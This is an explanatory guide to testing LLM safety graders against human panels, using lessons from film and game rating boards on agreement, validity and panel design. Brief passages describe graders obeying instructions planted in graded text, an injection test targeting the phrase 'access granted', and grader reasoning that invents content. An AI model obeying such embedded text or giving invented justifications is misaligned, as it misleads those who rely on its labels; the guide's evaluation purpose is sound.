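# How to test LLM graders of written safety policies against human panels, with lessons from age-rating boards

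## Rating boards, written criteria and automated graders

A rating board is a body that assigns age ratings to films, series or games under published criteria. An LLM grader is a large language model that receives a written policy and an item of content and returns a label for the item. Both work from a content policy, a text that defines which content falls into which category. Both can also be tested on whether another rater with the same text and item would have reached the same decision, and on whether the decision was right. Film boards are more than a century old, and boards have had to answer for their decisions to distributors, parents and parliaments for decades, so people who test LLM graders can use some of what the boards have learned.

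### How a board reaches a rating

Australia is a convenient example because much of its rating system is written down. The Classification Board, an independent statutory body that dates from 1917, watches films, plays games and rates them. Under the law, its membership should be broadly representative of the community, and recent members have included a cinema manager, an art valuer and a trainer of customs officers. Members take handwritten notes as they watch and use them to discuss the strongest moments.

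The Board assesses six classifiable elements: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. It judges their impact on a scale from very mild to very high, and each step corresponds to a category, as Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided* sets out. Australian Classification's *What are the ratings?* explains what the categories mean for audiences.

| Category | Impact | Effect |
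|---|---|---|
| G (General) | Very mild | Suitable for everyone |
| PG (Parental Guidance) | Mild | Under-15s should have a parent's guidance |
| M (Mature) | Moderate | Not recommended for under-15s |
| MA 15+ (Mature Accompanied) | Strong | Under-15s need a parent or guardian with them |
| R 18+ (Restricted) | High | Adults only |
| RC (Refused Classification) | Very high | Nobody may sell, hire, advertise or import it |

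The G, PG and M categories are only advisory. Legal restrictions begin at MA 15+, so a mistake between M and MA 15+ has consequences that a mistake between G and PG does not, although both are one step on the scale. Sexually explicit films have a separate category, X 18+, which has no impact level on the scale.

The criteria give raters a list of factors to weigh rather than an exact point at which mild becomes moderate. Impact rises when a depiction is detailed, prolonged, realistic or interactive, and falls when it is brief, implied, verbal or incidental. The Australian Government's (2012) film guidelines also require raters to consider context and the cumulative effect of the elements, so material acceptable in a category in one film may fall outside it in another.

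The Indian romance *Mithde* shows how much judgement this takes. Five armed men climb into a grandmother's courtyard and threaten her, and the hero fights them for about a minute in slow motion. The Board rated the film G because no blow visibly lands, there is no blood or injury, and the camera never shows the two opponents in the same shot (Classification Board and Classification Review Board, 2025). Someone who had read only a synopsis would probably have chosen a higher category.

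A decision also includes consumer advice, the short content warning beside the rating, such as "Mild violence and coarse language". The advice usually names the elements with the greatest impact. It can be wrong even when the rating is right, which affects how errors are counted.

### What an LLM grader does

The grader takes the policy and an item, which may be a user's message, a chatbot's answer, a whole conversation or a social media post. It outputs a label, often with the rule that the item breaks and its reasoning. Many papers call such a model an "LLM judge", and models built for safety work are also called "guard models" or "guardrails".

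One current example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download, which applies a policy that it receives only at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that writes its own policy on posts about cheating and supplies it to the model along with each post. For older safety classifiers, developers label thousands of examples under a policy and train a model on the labels. That model infers the boundary from the examples without receiving the policy, so changing the policy requires new training. When a grader reads the policy itself, its owner can edit the text instead. Several other models now work this way. *AdaGuard* (2026) lists DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard alongside OpenAI's model, and Qwen3Guard has its own ordered scale of safe, controversial and unsafe.

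Much of the published evidence on AI safety depends on graders. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), LLM graders check the models' answers to requests for forbidden content against the relevant policy. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that researchers also use guard models to score red-teaming attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

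Moderation is the second large use. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers, then sends the content they flag to a slower internal grader called Safety Reasoner. In some launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute.

Developers can also use graders to train models. The model produces an answer, the grader scores it under the policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes safety training for GPT-5 that centres on the output instead of on refusal. Training of that kind needs verdicts on more outputs than people could read. In moderation, a wrong label affects one post, but a grader that errs consistently during training trains the model to make the same error.

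OpenAI used a strict scoring rule in one internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard. The model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the labels under all of them matched the reference labels, which OpenAI took to be right. The larger version scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Under this rule, a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score 48%. OpenAI's warnings about the model are more informative than these scores. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and the grader's written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the grader applied the policy it was given.

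The label also depends on how the tester puts the question. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral, a small guard model, on a policy of the social network Bluesky. The testers asked the model ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, and took the label with the highest score, or "safe" if every score fell below 0.5. With a different threshold, the same model and policy could have produced different labels, so a test evaluates the combination of model, policy, prompt and threshold.

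### Three forms of automation in age rating

Rating an item involves identifying what it contains and deciding how the criteria apply to it. Boards and companies have automated different combinations of these two jobs.

For games, the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of rating authorities from around the world, automates the rating decision but relies on the developer to report what the game contains. IARC's *FAQs* describe the process. A developer who submits a game to a participating online store fills in a questionnaire about violence, profanity, nudity, gambling and so on. Fixed rules based on each authority's standards immediately turn the answers into a rating for each territory, and no authority examines the game before release. IARC's member authorities then monitor the ratings and correct them through the stores, and the American games board, the ESRB, tests products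 upon release. The Dutch system Kijkwijzer uses a similar questionnaire for films and television. In Australia, the IARC questionnaire produced 394,619 decisions in 2024–25, about 97% of the national total.

Streaming companies also have their own classification tools. Under Australian law the minister can approve a classification tool, which Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool* defines as a questionnaire, program or other interface that lets a person or an AI classify content. The IARC questionnaire is one of four approved tools. The other three, from Netflix, Amazon and the ratings company Spherex, cover films and series. An approved tool must produce ratings and advice consistent with the Board's. Its decisions have the same legal status as the Board's own, but the Board can revoke and replace them. Netflix's tool was the first approved, in 2016, and the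 Board still checks a small share of its decisions. Amazon's came into use in September 2024 and made 3,907 decisions by the end of the following June, while the Board made 829 in the full year.

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) used an AI tool for the first time to help rate HBO Max's entire catalogue before the streaming service opened in the United Kingdom on 26 March 2026. The tool flagged specific issues, such as violence, nudity or language, for human review. The BBFC's compliance officers, who rate its films, decided every final rating and wrote the content advice. The work took six months, and the BBFC estimates it would have needed around 1,570 officer working days without the tool. IBC, a media-industry outlet, reports that the BBFC did not use the catalogue to train the AI.

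The two figures are not directly comparable, because six months is elapsed time and 1,570 days is labour. A dozen officers would get through 1,570 working days in about six months without any AI. The BBFC's announcement does not say how many officer days the work took with the tool, so the saving is unknown. It also gives no figure for missed scenes, which are the main concern in this design. An officer can overrule a false alarm, but if officers rely on the flags to decide where to look, a scene that the tool misses may never reach a person. The BBFC is developing a further product, Mira, which records the strength, severity and timing of each issue, again with people overseeing the result. A government grant of £988,856 paid for a year's work on it from October 2025. The BBFC says Mira will reduce human error by catching details that the eye could miss. One could test this by planting known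 scenes and counting how many are caught.

An LLM grader normally has to find the relevant content, such as a veiled threat deep in a conversation, and then decide whether the policy forbids it. A wrong label alone does not show which step failed.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely raters agree when they apply the same policy to the same items, and validity is how accurate their labels are.

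Suppose ten film clips all belong in M. Two raters share a mistaken rule of thumb that violence without blood is always PG, so they put all ten clips in PG. They agree on every clip and are wrong every time. Two other raters are more careful, and each rates seven clips correctly, but they make their mistakes on different clips and so agree on only four of the ten.

Low agreement between raters limits their average accuracy. If every item has one right label, two raters who disagree on an item cannot both be right. So if they agree on a share *a* of the items, their average accuracy is at most (1 + *a*)/2, which is 70% when *a* is 40%. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because both raters can choose the same wrong label.

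If a third careful rater made three mistakes, all on clips that the other two labeled correctly, the majority vote would be right on all ten clips. This is the main reason to compare a grader with a human panel, in which several people label the same items independently, rather than with one person. Voting helps only with mistakes that people make separately. If most of the panel misreads the policy in the same way, the majority label is wrong too.

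IARC's rules give the same rating for the same answers every time, but that rating can still be wrong. In 2024–25 Australian checkers examined 4,621 of its decisions and revoked 3,841, or 83%. In 43% of those revocations only the consumer advice changed, so about 47% of the decisions checked had the wrong rating, far more often too low than too high. The checkers looked for problems in first-person shooters, gory games and simulated gambling, and examined only about 1% of the year's decisions, so these figures are not the error rate of the whole system. The counts also do not separate developers' wrong answers from faults in the rules.

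LLM graders can go wrong in a similar way. *LPG* (2026) reports that some guard models meant to follow a supplied policy kept their verdict on an unsafe item after researchers changed the rule it had violated. Such a model may be very consistent, and may agree with a panel on ordinary cases because its built-in idea of harm matches the policy there, but it will fail where the policy is unusual. *SingGuard* (2026) addresses this with training examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules.

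For an Australian classification tool, the right label is in effect the one the Board would have given. Most safety policies have no such authority, so a tester has to construct the reference label, usually by majority vote or by adjudication, in which raters settle a disagreement by discussion or a senior rater decides.

### How far the comparison holds

The analogy with age ratings holds best for the written criteria. Board guidelines and safety policies both describe severity in ordinary words and make the answer depend on context. Many safety policies also have ordered categories, although others have only "allowed" and "not allowed". Both also produce borderline cases, items for which the policy gives reasonable grounds for two adjacent labels. In Australia, accredited classifiers, who work in the industry and have trained and passed an exam, can send a title to the Board when they are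 not comfortable choosing between two ratings (Classification Board, 2025). An automated grader can't refer borderline items to anyone unless its owner builds in that option.

The items that boards and LLM graders rate are less alike, because a two-hour film provides its own context and a short text often does not. A board's closest equivalent to a short text is probably the trailer. According to BBFC's *Rate a Trailer*, officers are a little more cautious with trailers than with features, partly because a short, self-contained piece has less surrounding story to justify borderline content. A grader that sees one message from a long exchange usually lacks context in the same way.

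The same error rate has different consequences at different volumes. If the Australian Board got 1% of its 829 decisions in a year wrong, it would misrate about eight titles. Each decision has a written report, and viewers can complain. A grader with the same error rate that handles a million items a day would make ten thousand mistakes a day, and nobody would review most of them.

Some people try to fool the grader. Rating boards face a mild version of this problem, since a developer can leave things out of a questionnaire. An LLM grader may also obey instructions written into the text it is grading, whereas a board would not obey a line of dialogue in a film. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tries to make the model print "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting,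 so the numbers do not transfer directly to classification. Still, a test sample of ordinary posts would not reveal this weakness.

Policies also change at different rates. The BBFC revises its guidelines every four to five years, and Australia is working on the first full update of its guidelines since 1995. OpenAI changes the policies behind Safety Reasoner while its products are running. A study of a board's consistency can therefore stay useful for years, but a grader's test result applies only to the policy wording and model version tested.

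## How rating boards check that their own raters agree

A board can try to keep its raters consistent by training them, having them discuss titles together and letting a second body hear appeals. Testing whether these procedures work requires having people rate the same title separately and counting how often their ratings match. The Dutch age-rating system, Kijkwijzer, has done something close to this since 2005 and published results, so it is the best example of what such a check can find.

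### From answers to an age

Until 2001 a public board rated films in the Netherlands. For each day of viewing, its director put together a committee of five, which chose its own chair. The film, video and broadcasting industries then took over the work through the Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media (NICAM), which they had founded in 1999. NICAM replaced the committee with a questionnaire.

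Broadcasters and distributors now rate their own productions. Their employees, called coders, must take a course and an exam before they can use the rating form. A coder watches the production and answers questions about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drug and alcohol abuse, and coarse language, but does not propose an age. According to Kijkwijzer's description of its method, a program turns the answers into an age for each of these six subjects, and the highest age becomes the rating. The age steps have changed over the years. In one version they were all ages, 6, 9, 12 and 16, so a film that reached 16 for sex and 12 for violence got a 16 and the pictogram for sex.

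Coders who fill in the questionnaire only have to agree on what was on the screen, because a program turns their answers into an age rating. Two people who watch the same fight may differ on whether a ten-year-old should see it, but they are more likely to agree on whether anyone bled. The experts who wrote the questionnaire decided which age goes with which answer, and the program applies their decision to every coder's answers in the same way.

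Using a form also makes disagreements easier to trace. If one coder's form produces a 12 and another's a 16, they can compare the forms and find the question they answered differently. Committee members who give only a rating have to reconstruct their reasons first.

A production's final age rating is the highest age given to any of its six subjects. If a coder scores each subject correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, all six scores will be right for only 74% of productions. The final age will be right more often, because a small mistake on a subject far below the top doesn't change it. A single subject scored too high can raise the rating, but the rating comes out too low only when the coder underrates every subject that should have reached the top age. Anyone who breaks a safety policy into separate questions for an LLM grader should therefore report agreement on both the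 individual answers and the final result.

### What the Dutch tests measured

The Dutch Media Authority, the Commissariaat voor de Media, began supervising NICAM's quality control in January 2005. Its letter about that year, *Metatoezicht NICAM* (2006), describes a test in which every coder rated three fragments of ten to fifteen minutes on DVD. NICAM had set its own rating for each fragment, the "norm classification". On the first fragment 97% of coders matched it, on the second 68% and on the third 69%, an average of 78%.

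The 78% listed in the letter under intercoder reliability is how often coders matched NICAM, not how often they matched one another. It does allow a rough estimate of agreement between coders. On the second fragment, two coders picked at random would both match NICAM in 0.68 × 0.68, or 46%, of cases. They would agree on the same wrong rating in at most 0.32 × 0.32, or 10%, of cases, so they agreed between 46% and 56% of the time. Across all three fragments, the range is 63% to 69%, well below 78%.

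NICAM did not think the test showed how reliable real ratings were. It said that fragments had proved hard to rate, partly because coders struggled to apply words such as "often" to them, and that it would test a complete production from the following year. The Media Authority agreed that the results were not representative, but still found the test useful for retraining coders, finding troublesome questions and cleaning up the list of coders, which fell to about 110.

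The objection is fair for whole films. But the test also revealed a weakness in the questionnaire, because "often" is open to interpretation even in a two-hour film unless the form attaches a number to it. LLM graders also frequently see only fragments. A grader that has to decide from six messages whether a user "repeatedly" harasses someone has the same problem as the coders with the DVD.

For NICAM's second check, its staff draw a sample of productions that coders have already rated, produce a norm classification for each and count how often the two ratings match. In 2005 they matched for 93% of cinema films, 94% of music videos, 83% of television programmes and 81% of cinema trailers. The Media Authority called 90% or more good, 80% to 90% sufficient and anything lower insufficient.

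The published figure of 81% for trailers is odd because, according to the letter, 16 of the 74 trailers had no rating when they should have had one. That leaves at most 58 correct ratings, or 78%, so the 81% must have been calculated another way. The difference matters because 78% is insufficient on the Media Authority's scale and 81% is sufficient. Missing ratings are also a different kind of failure from wrong ones, because some companies did not know that trailers needed their own rating, and more training in the questionnaire would not have helped.

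The thresholds ignore how common each rating is. If 80% of television programmes belonged in "all ages", a coder who gave every programme that rating without watching would reach 80% agreement and count as sufficient. Statistics that correct for chance are designed to address this problem.

*Evaluatie NICAM* (Mulder, van Mil and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation that Dutch law required, is the fullest source for the later years. By then there were about 300 coders, and the annual test used one film or one episode of a series.

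| Share matching NICAM's norm | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders in the annual test | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Cinema films, spot check | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Television, spot check | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Video on demand, spot check | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

Mulder and colleagues conclude that the ratings are reliable because most coders match the norm, those who fail must retake the test, and the spot checks give high figures. They also report the Media Authority's remark that reliability had declined for cinema and television. By the 2006 thresholds, however, agreement would have counted as insufficient on the coder test in three of the four years and for video on demand in two.

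Each year's figure in the first row comes from a single production, so the figures are not evidence that coders got worse in 2016 and better in 2017. A harder episode would lower the score with no change in the coders, however many took the test. In the earlier DVD test, scores for two fragments differed by 29 points, even though the same people rated both in the same session. The same problem applies to testing an LLM grader. Adding people to the panel makes each item's reference label more stable, but measuring how the grader performs across the range of content it will grade requires more items.

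NICAM learns very little about this from its entrance exam, because an exam that almost everyone passes cannot separate careful coders from careless ones. Over the four years, 306 people took part in the training and 295 passed, about 96%. In the annual tests, between 15% and 37% of coders missed the norm, though both the people and the tests were different.

The spot checks are the better evidence on everyday ratings because they cover many productions. However, the evaluation gives percentages for 2015 to 2018 without the number of titles checked. If NICAM had checked thirty cinema films a year, for example, 87% would mean 26 correct and 93% would mean 28, and a difference of two films is too small to show a trend.

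In 2019 NICAM and the Media Authority agreed to check a random sample of 180 titles every two years, to show whether accuracy had moved more than 6% from its running two-year average. If true accuracy is 90%, a sample of 180 has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Two successive samples would differ by more than six points by chance about one time in seventeen. The sample is therefore large enough to flag a possible change in overall accuracy, but too small to measure accuracy in each medium precisely, because 60 titles each for cinema, television and video on demand would give margins of nearly eight points.

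Complaints suggest far fewer errors than any of these tests. In 2018 coders produced 8,092 ratings, viewers and others made 251 complaints, and NICAM changed 29 ratings as a result, or 0.36%. The lowest error rate in that year's three spot checks was 7%. If 7% of all ratings were wrong, that makes around 570, and NICAM corrected about one in twenty of them because of complaints. Many of the rest were presumably small errors that no viewer noticed or cared about. A developer who cites a low rate of user appeals as proof that a grader works is relying on the same kind of evidence.

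### The ten films

The Dutch government had to decide what would count as proof before most of these figures existed. Early in 2004 a parents' association, Ouders & Coo, said publicly that Kijkwijzer had rated ten films too low. The State Secretary for Education, Culture and Science investigated and found no indication that any of the ratings was inaccurate, according to her February letter, which Steenmeijer (2004) summarised in *Netherlands* for a European bulletin on media law. The State Secretary did accept the association's point that ratings matter even for films shown late in the evening, since a broadcaster may repeat them earlier. Television may show films rated 12 only from eight in the evening and films rated 16 only from ten. She also wanted comparisons with other countries to find the system's weak spots.

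A rating may be too low because a coder answered the questionnaire wrongly, or because the questionnaire attached too low an age to correct answers. A few other coders, working separately, could settle the first case by filling in the questionnaire again. In the second case, every careful coder would arrive at the same rating, so agreement would be perfect even if the parents were right that the rating was too low. Ten films picked by a critic cannot give an error rate, but they can reveal a fault in the questionnaire, because one film may be enough to show that it gives too little weight to something.

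For 2005, NICAM compared the ratings of 36 films with those in Germany, Austria, Britain, Denmark, Sweden and France. The Commissariaat voor de Media reports that 90.2% of the ratings matched, excluding those from France, which tends to rate films lower than the others. The exclusion may have been justified, since the letter describes the French system as less comparable, but leaving out the country whose ratings differ most still raises the agreement figure.

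Later comparisons covered 48 films a year. Whenever a Dutch rating differed from the other boards' ratings, NICAM looked at the film again, and according to Mulder and colleagues it never changed a rating as a result. NICAM was reviewing its own ratings, but it had a reasonable defence. Kijkwijzer warns only of possible harm, while other boards also consider context and whether a film is suitable for children.

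In 2011, Ouders & Coo made a new charge that coders had become more lenient with the checklist over the years and that supervision was poor. The minister rejected the charge in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dijkgraaf (SGP) aan de minister van Onderwijs* (2011), a set of parliamentary questions and answers. She quoted the Media Authority's verdict that the ratings in 2009 were reliable, valid, stable, consistent and accurate.

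That verdict does not really answer the parents' claim, because the spot checks compare coders with a norm that NICAM's staff set at about the same time. If the staff had become more lenient along with the coders, their ratings would still match. To test for drift, NICAM could have mixed some titles from 2002 into the coders' normal work, had them rated with the old questionnaire, and compared the new ratings with the old ones. None of the published figures comes from such a test, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim.

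### Boards that talk first

Most other well-known boards reach a rating through discussion or by reviewing one that someone else has proposed. These procedures can be good, but they leave little data for measuring how well raters agree.

In Australia, the Director of the Classification Board chooses which members will rate a title and how the Board records its decisions. The members also meet, generally every week, to discuss classification decisions (Classification Board, 2019). Members take notes alone while watching, then decide the rating through discussion. If they remain divided, there can be a majority and a minority view.

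Australia also has schemes in which trained people from the industry recommend a rating for certain games, television series and extra material on discs. The Board may accept or change the recommendation. The Classification Board (2015) explains that its members consider the recommendation before they decide. Someone who has just read "M, moderate violence" is no longer an independent second rater, so the rate at which the Board accepts recommendations would overstate how often the two sides would have agreed separately. Agreement between an LLM grader and a human panel would be overstated in the same way if the panel's members could see the grader's label.

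A distributor or another applicant who disputes a decision can go to the Classification Review Board, which is independent of the first board and convenes only when someone applies. The titles that get this second decision are far from a random sample, because people apply when they dislike a rating and think they might win, and the fee exists partly to discourage frivolous cases. In 1997, distributors asked the old Dutch board to reconsider five ratings, and it lowered two of them from 16 to 12, one for the James Bond film *Tomorrow Never Dies* and one for a commercial for *Starship Troopers*. The board changed 40% of the ratings that distributors disputed, which doesn't mean that two committees would disagree about 40% of all films.

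The American film board, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), uses parents as raters. They discuss a film after watching it and decide the rating by majority vote, and distributors who object can go to an appeals board. At the ESRB, several trained raters review footage from the publisher and recommend a rating. The BBFC's compliance officers refer difficult films to senior colleagues. Any of these boards could calculate an agreement statistic, but only if each rater writes down a rating before discussing the material with colleagues.

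In PEGI, the European rating system for games, publishers rate their own games and NICAM then checks the ratings, as Gosselt, van Hoof and colleagues (2008) describe in *Horen, zien en verkrijgen?*. Publishers have a commercial interest in the result, so a correction by NICAM may reflect that interest as much as an honest difference in reading the criteria. If PEGI's complaints committee decided that a game needed a higher age rating, the game was off sale until the publisher had reprinted the packaging. Such a strong incentive probably makes publishers cautious, which could produce ratings that are consistently too high.

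### Why a consensus is not a measurement

Suppose three board members watch a film close to the Australian border between M and MA 15+, and each would independently choose MA 15+ with a probability of 70%. All three will start from the same rating only 37% of the time. Otherwise, they will split two to one. If the member in the minority always gives way after discussion, the file will show a unanimous decision every time, just as it would for a film whose rating nobody could doubt.

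The unanimity is weak evidence even of the board's own consistency. Suppose a second panel of three, drawn from the same pool, rated the film without knowing the first result, and the initial majority always prevailed in both panels. The two panels would give the film the same rating only 66% of the time. That is slightly better than the 58% for two individual members, but far below the 100% agreement each panel would record among its members.

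Board members who discuss a rating may come to agree for a good reason, such as one member pointing out a brief shot that the others missed. They may also agree because they defer to the most senior person or want to finish. The final vote doesn't show which of these happened. If three members vote after persuading each other, their votes are closer to one independent observation than to three.

Counts of split decisions keep only slightly more information. In a panel of five, six of the ten possible pairs of members agree in a 4–1 vote, but only four do in a 3–2 vote. A report that labels both "majority decision" hides that difference. If the members voted after discussing the case, even the exact tallies show only the disagreement that remained afterward.

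Discussion is still worthwhile because it probably helps a board with its main job, which is to get each film right. To measure agreement as well, the board can, with very little extra work, have each rater write down a rating and the main reason for it before anyone speaks, and keep those first ratings beside the final one. It can then use the first ratings to measure agreement and the final decision as the reference label. To check how stable its final decisions are, it can occasionally give the same film to two separate panels.

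### What parents would have chosen

A rating that follows the criteria exactly can still surprise the public. In Kijkwijzer's own example, a serious documentary may get "all ages" because it contains nothing harmful, although it is far too complicated for a young child. A parent who takes the rating to mean "suitable for everyone" will think it wrong, even though every coder filled in the form correctly.

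The Dutch have mostly used surveys to find out what the public thinks. In two 2004 surveys, 84% and 93% of respondents considered the ratings at least reasonably reliable, and the Media Authority regarded such surveys as the best indicator of validity. In 2017, 94% of parents called the age advice reliable. These surveys measure trust, which parents can have in a rating without having seen the film, and most parents check a rating because they haven't seen it.

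Walsh and Gentile used a more demanding design in *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* (2001). Parents used a standard form to evaluate American films, programmes and games, including the ages each product suited, and the study compared their answers with the industry's ratings. The parents agreed when the industry rated a product unsuitable for children, but they disagreed with many of the ratings that declared a product suitable for children of a given age. Products for adolescents caused the most concern, and violence was the main marker of disagreement. A single agreement figure for all ratings would have averaged the high agreement on products rated unsuitable for children with the lower agreement on those rated suitable.

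These parents were saying what they considered suitable, not applying the industry's criteria. Their disagreement is therefore evidence about the criteria and the people who set them, more than about the raters' consistency. A similar issue arose in Dutch parliamentary questions in 2011, when an MP asked whether Kijkwijzer would add a criterion for loutish behaviour. The minister thought that the pictograms for violence and coarse language already covered it, but she had asked NICAM to check whether such behaviour carried enough weight, which more training for coders could not have settled.

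Anyone who tests an LLM grader faces the same choice when writing the panel's instructions. Panelists can apply the policy as written, which can show whether the grader applies it correctly, or they can say what they themselves would allow, which tests the policy. If a panel mixes the two, a disagreement with the grader could mean that the grader misapplied the policy or that the panelists disagree with the policy itself.

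## Assembling the human panel and the test sample

Who should sit on a panel also depends on whether the panel will apply the policy or judge it. A company testing how well a grader applies its harassment policy could recruit the staff who wrote the policy, outsiders trained on the text, or users who have received abuse. Any of these panels could produce sensible labels, but the grader would probably get a different score against each. The tester therefore has to decide what the labels should represent before recruiting anyone.

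### Who should rate

The people who wrote a policy know what they meant, so their labels are the best guide to the owner's intention. They also know things the text leaves out, such as an exception the team agreed on without adding it to the policy. The grader receives only the text, so it loses points for breaking unwritten rules. The company should want to find these gaps, but they are faults in the document, and scoring the grader against the writers' labels mixes them with the grader's own mistakes.

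Trained lay raters are the best main panel for most tests of a written policy. Like the grader, they have little to go on besides the policy, so their labels show what a careful reader takes the text to mean. The policy's writers can then label a hundred or so of the same items separately. If the lay raters agree with one another on an item but not with the writers, the writers probably left something out of the text.

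Raters need specialist knowledge to apply some policies. Few lay raters, for example, can tell whether a chatbot's instructions for a chemical synthesis would work. But specialists may disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI answers about mental health. It measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. For a single rater, this was 0.27 overall and 0.09 on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreements followed differences between their clinical frameworks.

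Recruiting more experts might not solve this. If clinicians of one school consider a reply supportive and those of another consider it harmful, the majority label depends on how many of each the tester recruited. The policy's owner has to decide which school the policy follows. Three people are too few to show how much specialists disagree in general, but a tester can run the same check on a small group before paying for a large one.

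A panel meant to represent the public has to be much bigger. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that a representative picture of people's beliefs takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators per item. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. The estimate of dozens or hundreds is consistent with sampling arithmetic, since a tester needs about 96 randomly selected users per post to estimate, within ten percentage points, what share of users would call it harassment. Five users are too few to represent the rest, even if the tester carefully balances their ages and backgrounds.

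Panelists' backgrounds still matter on a small panel. Röttger and colleagues review research that found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. They recommend a diverse group even when everyone applies the same guidelines, because no guidelines cover every case and people fill the gaps with their own judgement. A mixed panel is less likely to fill every gap the same way.

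The Australian Classification Board acts as both trained rater and public representative. The law requires it to consider the "standards of morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable adults". But in 2024–25 the Board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members, according to the annual report of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board, so its decisions are a small trained group's judgement of what reasonable adults accept. A lay panel that applies a policy with words like "offensive" or "gratuitous" is also judging what reasonable adults accept, and its labels have the same limits.

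### What to ask the panel

Röttger and colleagues call annotation "descriptive" when people give their own view and "prescriptive" when they apply a single view set out in the guidelines. To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

People in the first group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and pairs of them agreed on 74% of posts on average. The second group had detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and their agreement was 94%. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and their agreement was 72.5%. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.20 for the first group, 0.78 for the second and 0.15 for the third.

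People in the third group knew they were supposed to apply criteria, but without detailed criteria they agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions. A panel therefore needs the full policy and enough time to consult it. If the tester gives the grader a twelve-page policy and the panel a one-paragraph summary, the two are doing different tasks.

The experiment does not show that the second group's labels were right. Guidelines that counted every post with a slur as hateful could also produce very high agreement, including on posts where someone quotes the slur to complain about it.

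The instructions also determine what a disagreement means. When panelists give their own views, a three-to-two split may accurately record differing opinions, and a low agreement score isn't evidence of poor work. When they apply a policy, a split means someone made a mistake or the policy doesn't settle the case. A company that wants both kinds of answer should use different people for each, or ask for personal views only after the panel has finished labelling under the policy.

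### How the panel should work

Panelists should work alone and label exactly the same material the grader receives. If the grader receives one message and the panel reads the whole conversation, they may disagree only because the grader lacked context. The effect of context is worth testing in a separate run.

Panelists should not see the grader's labels or one another's. They also shouldn't know how the tester picked the items, because someone who expects half of them to be violations will look harder for violations. Australia's checks of its classification tools are not blind. The Board often does a thorough check because it already thinks a rating may be wrong, so the checkers know the rating and that it is in doubt. That suits enforcement, which aims to find and fix errors, but it would bias a measurement.

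The panel needs a practice round on items that will not appear in the test. After labelling twenty or thirty of them, panelists can compare answers and ask the policy's owner about unclear phrases. The owner should add any clarification to the policy and give the grader the new version, so that the panel and the grader apply the same rules. Once the test begins, panelists should not discuss an item until everyone has recorded a first label.

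Each panelist should label some items twice, at least a week apart and without being told which items are repeats. Suppose panelists match their own earlier labels on 88% of repeats but match one another on only 70% of items. Lapses of attention cannot explain most of that gap, so the panelists probably read the policy differently. If both figures were about 70%, the panelists would be either careless or undecided. People remember striking items, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Forty repeats per person can identify a very erratic panelist but are too few to rank the others, because 36 matches out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 77% to 96%.

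The tester should save every label, not only the majority label, with the panelist's identity, the date and a short reason. These records can show, for example, which panelists are consistently strict. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for language teaching, uses a statistical model that gives each rater a fixed offset, so that a harsh rater's low scores are not mistaken for bad answers. Its human validation had only about three raters per item and many gaps in the ratings. It recommends releasing items in batches, and only releasing the next batch when every item in the current one has enough ratings.

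Tiredness and distress can also affect labels. Australian Board members have a one-to-one session with a psychologist every quarter and can talk daily, if necessary, about what they have watched. People who spend a week reading threats and descriptions of abuse need similar support, and shorter shifts.

### How many raters and how many items

The budget usually forces a choice between more raters per item and more items. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, assumes 25 judgements per rater-hour and calls that conservative. At that rate, 80 rater-hours yield 2,000 judgements, enough for five raters to judge each of 400 items or three raters to judge each of about 667.

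Suppose there are two possible labels and each rater is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The majority label is right 90% of the time with three raters and 94% with five, so even a perfect grader would score only 90% or 94%. Increasing the sample from 400 items to 667 would narrow the confidence interval for agreement from about eight points to six, but it would not make the reference labels more accurate. Five raters on fewer items is probably the better choice here. The benefit is smaller on hard items, because if each rater is right only 60% of the time, the majority of five is right 68% of the time.

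A tester can get the same labels as a panel of five for less money by starting with three raters and adding two more only when the three disagree. If the first three agree, two more votes cannot change the majority. In the 80% example, about half the items would need only three raters, and the average would be just under four per item. The tester should calculate agreement between panelists using only the first three ratings of each item, because the extra ratings are all on items that people found difficult.

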